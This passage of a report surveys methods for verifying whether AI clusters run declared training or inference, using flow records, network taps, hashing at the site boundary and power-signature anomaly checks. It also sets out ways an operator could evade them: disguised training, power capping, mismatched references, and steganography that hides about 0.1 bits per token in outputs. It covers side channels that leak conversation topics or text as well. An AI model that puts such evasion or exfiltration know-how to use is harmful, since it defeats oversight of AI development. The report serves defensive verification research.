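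Slow wiring is good evidence that a site isn't training a large model across many servers, unless it uses a method that exchanges gradients only once in many steps. Fast wiring is much weaker evidence that a site is doing such training, because supercomputers also need fast links for simulations, and an operator who has finished a training run can serve the model from the same cluster the next day without rewiring it. An inspector who knows the full topology can therefore tell what the cluster is able to run, but not what it has run.

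This asymmetry suits a rule that restricts capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes limits on the bandwidth between chips as relatively promising. Such a limit would have to be low enough to obstruct training but high enough to allow serving, so it works only if serving needs much less communication than training.

### Traffic from serving

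The text a service sends its users is tiny compared with the gradients exchanged in training. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) consider a site with 200,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. They assume each token is sent in its own message with about 200 bytes of packaging. A token is roughly 4.5 characters, so the site would send out about 82 gigabytes a second, or 0.4 megabytes per GPU. In the training example, each GPU sends about 1.2 gigabytes a second to other replicas, almost 3,000 times as much.

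But this compares the text that leaves a site with the traffic inside one, and a model too large for a single chip also produces heavy internal traffic when it serves users. If an operator splits every layer of Llama 3 70B among eight GPUs, the chips combine their partial results twice in each of the 80 layers, and each result is a list of 8,192 numbers per token. With 16-bit numbers and a ring exchange, each chip sends about 4.6 megabytes for every token, about a million times the size of the token's text. This traffic usually stays inside one server, so it can't be measured at the network switches that connect servers.

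Traffic in mixture-of-experts models can travel much further, because an operator may spread the sub-networks, called experts, over dozens or hundreds of GPUs. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes mixture-of-experts designs as the dominant choice for scaling language models.

A hypothetical model has 60 layers with experts, represents each token as 7,000 16-bit numbers, and sends it to eight experts on other GPUs in every layer. Each copy of a token's numbers takes up 14 kilobytes, so sending eight copies out and eight results back in all 60 layers takes about 13 megabytes per token. At 2,000 tokens a second per GPU, each GPU would send about 27 gigabytes a second, more than 20 times the gradient traffic in the training example. Shorter number formats and sensible placement of the experts would reduce this traffic, but a bandwidth limit that allowed such a service would also allow the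 training run.

Services that read prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another also have to send the stored results from the first group to the second. For a 16,000-token prompt to Llama 3 70B, these results take up about 5 gigabytes.

Engineers who plan clusters account for communication in both training and inference. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a tool that predicts a cluster's speed from a description of its workload and hardware, models communication for both. Its network predictions stay within 8% of those from ns-3, an established network simulator.

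The volume of internal traffic is a poor guide to the workload class, at least for mixture-of-experts models, but the pattern may be a better one. Each training step ends with a burst of gradients between the same machines, and these bursts follow the same cadence as the cluster's power. In serving, expert traffic runs through every layer of every pass. Kimpson and colleagues note that tokens don't spread evenly among the experts, so the work in each step varies with the mix of requests. Mixture-of-experts training also produces expert traffic, but it still needs the gradient bursts.

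### Reconstructing jobs from flow records

Data centre operators commonly monitor their switches, the devices that pass data between servers. The resulting flow records list when each transfer started, how long it lasted, how much data it moved, and which addresses and switches it involved, but they do not include the data itself.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used flow records to find slow jobs on a commercial platform for training language models. Customers rent GPUs and don't disclose how they configure their jobs, so the operator starts with little more than a list of machines.

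The researchers' program first sorts the GPUs into jobs by grouping any two that exchange data and merging groups that share a member. Because traffic inside a server never reaches the switches, one job can appear as several groups. For example, the first GPU in every server might communicate through the switches only with other first GPUs, and the second only with other seconds. The program therefore also merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers.

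The program then works out how each job divides its work among GPUs. GPUs that hold different layers of a model pass intermediate results along a pipeline in transfers of a constant size, while GPUs in different replicas exchange gradients, usually in transfers of several sizes. For each pair of GPUs, the program uses long gaps in the traffic to separate training steps, then counts the different transfer sizes within each step. It labels the pair as part of a pipeline if most steps contain only one size, and as exchanging gradients if not.

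A further check corrects some of these labels. If GPU A exchanges gradients with B, and B with C, A and C must hold copies of the same part of the model, so a pipeline label between them is wrong. Finally, the program marks the end of each gradient burst as the end of a step, which gives a timeline for every GPU.

One minute of records was enough to find 19 jobs among 2,880 GPUs, and the users who ran them confirmed the result. In five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, one minute was also enough for the program to label every communicating pair correctly. Without the correction, it labelled 96% of the pairs correctly. For a separate job of the same size, Jiang and colleagues compared the timeline with logs from the training program and found an error of at most 0.3%.

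This is strong evidence that an observer can reconstruct a training run's schedule without access to its data, but all the test jobs were training, so it isn't evidence that the method can distinguish training from inference. The program has only two labels for a pair of communicating GPUs, so it would also have to give one of them to pairs in a mixture-of-experts inference service. The customers also had no reason to disguise their work.

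Flow records might also improve estimates of the amount of computation, although Jiang and colleagues didn't try this. If each of 64 replicas sends 276 gigabytes of gradients per step, the ring formula gives 140 gigabytes of gradients, or 70 billion weights at 16 bits each. Pipeline transfers grow with the number of tokens. If the model represents each token as 8,192 16-bit numbers, 1 gigabyte passed forward from one stage to the next means about 61,000 tokens, or 3.9 million across the 64 replicas. At six operations per weight for each token, a step takes about 1.6 × 10^18 operations.

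This calculation doesn't require knowing the energy per operation, the least certain part of any estimate from power, but it has other uncertainties. With 32-bit gradients, the same traffic would mean half as many weights. Some training programs also send the weights between chips during each step, which increases the traffic. The verifier would also need to know the model's dimensions, and an operator could add meaningless data to any transfer.

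### Network taps

A network tap copies the data itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses taps at two levels. A tap on the links between chips, or between a chip and its memory, would capture the most, but those links carry terabytes a second, use proprietary designs and often sit inside the same package as the chip. A tap on the links between servers would be easier to build, since the equipment is slower, more modular and more openly documented, but it would miss everything that stays inside a server.

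The taps would record random samples of whatever enters or leaves the chips, including the kernels, because they couldn't store everything. At 100 gigabytes a second, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, and even a 1% sample would amount to about 86 terabytes a day.

Most of the data moving between servers would be gradients and intermediate results, but training text also has to reach the chips from storage. A tap on that route could record evidence of what the work is for, which a power meter cannot, but it could also record the operator's trade secrets and its customers' conversations. The proposal therefore keeps the logs on chips that both sides have secured. If the operator's machines encrypt their traffic to one another, the operator would also have to give those chips access to the keys.

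Analysis remains the largest gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as unsolved the problem of using kernels and sampled data to establish that a cluster ran only the program its operator described.

Kimpson and colleagues object that network taps require a verifier to trust hardware the operator controls. This is true of flow records, which come from the operator's own switches. The objection applies less to a separate device that both sides have inspected and sealed in a tamper-evident case, although that device would still miss any traffic sent over cables it doesn't monitor. Similarly, a power meter would miss electricity from a second supply to the building.

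### What crosses the site boundary

A training run can keep nearly all its traffic inside the site. A data set of 200 billion tokens is less than a terabyte of text, and the only large output may be the finished weights, which take up 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-weight model. A service open to the public has to send out answers all day.

If a power trace shows that 200,000 GPUs are busy while almost no data leaves the building, the site probably isn't serving outside customers. It could be training a model, but it could also be running simulations or generating text for later use on the same machines.

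The number of bytes that leave a site is also a rough measure of how much it serves. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) estimated that commercial chatbots put between 1 and 56 tokens in each message. If each message carries 200 bytes of packaging, a service that sends one token at a time would use about 25 times as many bytes for the same text as one that sends 56.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to preserve evidence of everything that crosses the boundary without showing it to the verifier. Devices on every outside connection would calculate hashes of the data. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change at all, and nobody can feasibly work back from it to the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes. If the verifier later questioned a particular period, the operator would have to produce the original data for a secure facility, which would check that they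 matched the hashes.

The scheme is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of a hidden training run out of the building unnoticed, and it depends on physical monitoring to rule out any other connection. It doesn't detect the run directly, and a hash alone doesn't show what kind of work produced the data.

Even then, ordinary answers could carry hidden information, because language models choose at random among several acceptable words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could hide about 0.1 bits per token even if the verifier reran the computations with the same random choices. For their 200,000-GPU site, this comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The estimate assumes the site serves at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. The researchers suggest that fully reproducible inference could bring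 the figure close to zero. They have specified the device but not yet tested it in hardware.

### When traffic reveals content

Traffic patterns sometimes reveal something about encrypted data, because encryption hides a message's content but not its length. Many chatbots send each token as soon as the model generates it, so the sizes of successive messages follow the lengths of successive words.

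McDonald and Bar Or tested whether these patterns could reveal the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each phrasing 100 times, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages and tested them on phrasings left out of the training data.

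The researchers scored the classifiers on their average precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that were about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flagged. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and random guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored more than 97% for 17 of the models and 71% for the most resistant one.

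McDonald and Bar Or also considered traffic in which only one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic. They project that, for those 17 models, an observer could find a fifth of these conversations with no false alarms. This projection is much less certain than the main result, and the researchers advise reading it cautiously. At that ratio, a false-alarm rate of one in 50,000 would make half of the flags wrong, and the experiment included fewer than 12,000 unrelated conversations per model, too few to measure such a low rate reliably.

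Padding the messages with random text, sending several tokens together and inserting dummy messages generally helped, but none removed the risk entirely. On GPT-4o mini, which the researchers describe as resistant to these measures, each one lowered the score by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. In a few tests on other models, dummy messages did not lower it. Sending at least five tokens together removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, though some services that already did this were still vulnerable. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after the researchers warned them, so the original scores may not apply to their current services.

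The result covers only what users ask about, a small part of what a model is for. An observer also has to choose the topic in advance and collect examples from the same service. The method wouldn't apply to a training run that sends no answers to users.

Expert routing can reveal far more, because the router chooses experts according to the text. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tried to recover text using only a list of the experts that handled each token. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model that picks four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to pick four experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to about 15 bits. Identifying a token in the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes fewer than 18 bits. Choices in different layers carry much of the same information, but 24 layers together can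 still carry more than enough to identify the token.

Nuriyev and Kulp ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from the model's expert choices. On new passages of 32 tokens, the second network recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler network that considered each token separately recovered 63.1%. Replacing some of the choices with random ones reduced accuracy but didn't prevent reconstruction.

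These figures assume that the observer has every choice from all 24 layers and has trained the decoder on the same model. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't obtain the choices from a physical measurement, test accuracy with only some of the layers, or establish how well the method works on long texts.

They point out that if each expert has its own GPU, an observer could infer the choices from which GPUs are active. In a busy service, however, each GPU receives tokens from many users at once, so the observer would have to separate them. The total load on each expert might still indicate something coarser, such as which languages a service is handling. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that the early and late layers route tokens in language-specific ways, though it examined the models' routing decisions, not network traffic.

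Expert routing might therefore distinguish two training runs of the same mixture-of-experts model that differ only in their data. Different texts would produce different patterns of tokens across the chips, which a sufficiently detailed recording could in principle show. Recovering the text would be harder than in Nuriyev and Kulp's experiment, because the router changes throughout training. A decoder fitted to the router's choices on one day might not work the next, and fitting a new one would require samples of the text that the verifier was trying to identify.

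## Declared work: asking whether a trace matches what the operator said

Most of the methods described so far start with an unfamiliar trace and try to work out what produced it. If the operator has to declare what its machines are running, the verifier has the easier task of checking whether the trace looks like the declared work. In a test on one GPU, a check of this kind, built without any examples of training, flagged nearly all hidden training.

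A declaration can be brief or detailed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a format in which the operator labels each job as training or inference and states where in memory the weights, training data and users' data will be. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe a much fuller record of a training run. It includes saved copies of the weights, the data, the settings and the random seed, so someone else could repeat the run. A power trace can test only the parts of a declaration that affect the chip's power.

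### Why a declaration reduces the information needed

Suppose a verifier has a trace x and wants to know which of n kinds of work produced it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of kind k is

P(k | x) = P(x | k)P(k) / [P(x | 1)P(1) + … + P(x | n)P(n)]

where P(k) is the probability of that kind of work before the verifier looks at the trace, and P(x | k) is the probability that such work would produce the trace. The sum has to cover everything the machine might be doing. The verifier therefore needs to know what every kind of work looks like, including disguised training and programs that nobody has recorded.

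To test a declaration, the verifier only needs to know what the declared work looks like. It can give each trace a score for how unusual it is and calculate

p = P(a score at least this high | the declared work)

If the declared work produces a score this high in only one window out of 200, the verifier has a reason to investigate, even without knowing what else might have been running.

A p-value of 0.005 doesn't mean that the declaration has a 0.5% chance of being true. That probability also depends on how often operators make false declarations and what the traces look like when they do. A high p-value means only that the declared work could have produced the trace, and other work might have produced it too. Kimpson and colleagues' bound on hidden computation therefore assumes that the declared work took place.

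### Labelled examples and recorded signatures

Scher and Thiergart distinguish two ways to check a chip's work from outside. In what they call the default approach, the verifier runs many kinds of permitted and prohibited work on its own chips, labels the recordings and trains a classifier on them. It then applies the classifier to the operator's chips. Gargiulo and Kulp's random forest is one such classifier.

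The default approach may fail when the operator's models, software or even chips differ from those the verifier used for its examples. The operator can also alter its work to fool the classifier. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%. An operator could slow its training to 20% to match inference, and a government determined to break an agreement might accept a run that takes twice as long.

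In the second approach, the verifier records signatures of permitted work on the operator's own chips. An inspector gets temporary access to the code, confirms that a permitted job is running, and records measurements such as power and network activity. After that, the verifier needs only new measurements, as long as they stay close to the signature. If they don't, inspectors look at the code again. A signature might cover, for example, one 70-billion-weight model with 8-bit numbers on 128 H100s. Scher and Thiergart leave open whether the same model on 16 chips would need a separate signature.

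A signature check is harder to evade than a classifier because hidden training has to look like the particular job the operator declared, not just some kind of permitted work. The approach also suits sites that use most of their chips to serve a few popular models, because inspectors would need to record only a few signatures.

The main drawback is that inspectors would need access to the code, and would need it again whenever the operator introduced a substantially different workload. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site, with limited contact with their home country, to keep them from passing on secrets. They also acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code that is running.

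### A test on one H200

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that used signals from outside the chip for a signature check, and ran one in 2026. A Rogowski coil on the supply cable of one H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. The other runs included ordinary training, disguised training and non-AI computing. All the AI jobs used a language model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

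Kimpson's five kinds of disguise included alternating training with declared inference, running both at once on the same chip, changing the timing of the training steps, and lowering the chip's power limit.

The check reduces each five-second window of current to 25 numbers, adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's features. It then scores the window with an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual data. Each tree in the forest chooses a feature and a cut-off at random, divides the windows into two groups, and keeps dividing them in the same way. A window that differs from the rest tends to end up alone after only a few divisions. Its score is

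s = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of divisions needed to isolate the window and c is the average for random data of the same size. With the software's standard settings, c is about 10.2. A window that takes ten divisions scores about 0.51, and one that takes five scores about 0.71.

Kimpson fitted the forest to 680 windows of declared work, then set the threshold at 0.629, which 5% of windows from separate recordings of decode and idling exceeded. Neither step used examples of training.

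The check flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows in every disguised group, and all of them when training and inference ran side by side on the chip. Kimpson used these recordings while developing the method, so the results are weaker evidence than a test on fresh data, even though the forest wasn't fitted to any of these windows.

Kimpson then ran the check continuously over recordings from a separate day. A new window began every second. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold, and ended after five in a row scored below it. The recordings contained 192 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, lasting from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. Kimpson excluded four that the recordings cut short, and the check detected all the other 188.

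The median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds, which is shorter than a window because a window can look unusual when only part of it contains training. In 47 episodes, an alarm was already on when training began, so the median covers only the remaining 141.

For comparison, Kimpson also fitted a classifier of Gargiulo and Kulp's design to labelled recordings from the same GPU. It found all 188 episodes as well. The two methods differed more in the alarms they raised when no training was running:

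| Work on the chip | Hours monitored | Signature check | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared decode | 0.475 | No alarms | 3 alarms |
| Declared idling | 8.35 | 1 alarm | No alarms |
| Undeclared non-AI work | 0.95 | In alarm 99.8% of the time | No alarms |

The signature check raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for about 95% of that time. The check raised no alarms during the 28.5 minutes of decode, which is too short a period to show how often a busy service would set off false alarms. The true rate during decode could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, at 95% confidence. The day's recordings contained no prefill.

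At one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, a site with 10,000 GPUs would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A verifier could require more evidence before raising an alarm. When Kimpson required all five consecutive windows to exceed the threshold, the check still found every episode. However, none of these tests covered more than one GPU.

Kimpson also fixed the disguises in advance, so the tests didn't include an operator who adjusts its training in response to the check. They didn't include the mixture of LoRA training and inference that was hardest to detect in earlier studies, either.

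### What an alarm means

An alarm from the signature check means that the chip ran something unlike its declared work, but not necessarily that it was training a model. The undeclared non-AI jobs, including dense matrix multiplication, kept the alarm on almost continuously. Kimpson counts this as correct because nobody had declared those jobs.

The size of the score doesn't help to identify the work, because hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI jobs all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68. The two ranges overlapped only because the first window of each decode run looked unusual, but even without those windows the gap between them was small.

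One of Kimpson's runs performed complete training steps but discarded every update to the weights. The check flagged every window of this run, as it did for real training. Kimpson and colleagues had already found the same confusion in simulated facility power, and this run showed it in the measured current of a real chip.

If the agreement requires operators to declare everything they run, an alarm for the run with discarded updates is correct. If it prohibits only training new models, the operator may not have broken it, and the verifier would need to find out whether any new weights exist.

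Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. The operator may have made an honest mistake or needed to change its plans. Since the classifier flagged none of the non-AI jobs, a verifier could use it after an alarm to judge whether the undeclared work was training. However, a classifier may be unreliable on work that differs from the examples it learned from.

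### Two classifiers and the same inference

Kimpson tested this by rebuilding two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings. One had learned from their ordinary training, inference and non-AI recordings. The other, the "hardened" version, had also learned from their examples of disguised training. Kimpson applied both to the new recordings from the H200, at the default threshold for calling a window training:

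| Windows | Ordinary classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 100% | 100% |
| Declared decode | 0% | 0% |
| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, with neither job held back | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are the share of windows that each classifier labelled as training. The hardened classifier detected the hidden training but also labelled every window of permitted prefill as training. The ordinary classifier labelled nearly all of the prefill correctly but missed all of the hidden training. The hardened classifier may have learned to treat more inference-like work as training because some of the disguised examples mixed training with inference.

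A verifier with only one of these classifiers would have had no warning of the classifier's mistakes. Both did well on decode and honest training, and the verifier could not have told from either one's design how it would classify prefill.

The test is limited because all 170 prefill windows came from a single run and the two teams recorded and filtered the current differently. When Kimpson tested a rebuilt classifier on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, its average F1 score was 0.891, below the 0.955 they reported. The exact percentages might therefore change with better-matched equipment. But both teams used the same type of GPU, and a verifier would usually face larger differences than these.

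Labelled examples can work well when they come from the chip under inspection. Kimpson's own classifier, trained on declared work from that GPU, flagged only 4% of the prefill. It also detected nearly all the disguised training, although it flagged only 76% of the windows in one run with altered timing.

### Keeping the signatures accurate

A signature check depends just as heavily on its reference, the set of recordings that defines normal work. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference but included decode, the check flagged every prefill window, even though the same model was running. With prefill included, it flagged one window in 170. One check can therefore cover several kinds of declared work, but only if inspectors record each kind. Kimpson didn't test this on an operator that serves many models to a changing number of users.

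Signatures can also drift from day to day. Across five decode runs on four days, the check flagged only five of 850 windows, each the first of its run. But three of those runs were part of the reference, so they provide little evidence about how the check would perform on new recordings. Idling was less stable, with 0.1% of idle windows flagged on one day and 9% on the next.

A reference from a single day did much worse. Kimpson fitted a simpler check to ten windows from about four minutes of one decode run, then repeated this with runs from two other days. On average, it flagged 11% of the remaining windows from the same run and 29% of decode windows from other days. Ten windows is a very small sample, so a longer recording might do better, but the difference between days suggests that inspectors should record over several visits. The experiment lasted less than a week, so it doesn't show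 whether a signature stays accurate after months of software updates and hardware repairs.

An incomplete reference often causes constant alarms that make the gap easy to notice, as happened when prefill was missing. But some gaps make the check too lenient, as can training that an operator slips in while inspectors are recording the reference. The check then misses hidden training but raises no alarms during declared work, so inspectors can't distinguish it from a reliable one by watching declared work alone. Kimpson compares the problem to nuclear warhead verification, in which inspectors check a weapon against a template and have to establish that the template is genuine.

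A verifier can test for such failures by having the chip run some training openly and seeing whether the check flags it. One of Kimpson's faulty versions flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, so this test would have exposed it. But a check that catches obvious training can still miss training that looks more like the declared work, so the test cases need to include some that are hard to detect.

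A reference can also match more than the verifier intended. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes the reverse of Kimpson's check, a model fitted only to power readings from training Llama language models. The model placed the training of Qwen, a different family of language models, close to the reference, and placed inference and the training of an image-recognition network further away. This would be useful for checking a declaration of only "language-model training", but less useful if the operator had declared a particular Llama model, because training a Qwen model instead might still produce a match.

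### Whether the declared purpose is true

Checking that a site ran only its declared work is separate from checking that the work was allowed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the proposal by Cankaya and colleagues to record hashes of a site's traffic, addresses the first task and explicitly leaves out the second. A signature check has the same limit, because training runs that differ only in their data can leave matching power traces. An operator that declared medical fine-tuning could later train on instructions for cyberattacks and still match the recorded signature.

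Scher and Thiergart also think that, during inference, a model answering questions about sports would have a very similar signature to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. They treat this as an advantage, because inspectors could record the signature while the model handled harmless questions, and the operator could later use the model for sensitive work without showing them the content. But if the signature doesn't depend on the questions, the verifier can't use it to check what the operator says the questions are about.

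*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests getting evidence about the content from secure software on the machines, which could check whether the code, data and models have the required properties, including the results of safety evaluations. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning parts of a declared training run in a data centre that both sides trust, where the verifier could use the full record to examine the data as well as the model. Either method could show that the medical fine-tuning run had used instructions for cyberattacks, but could not fully establish what the operator intended to do with a model, since training on software flaws can prepare it to repair them or exploit them.
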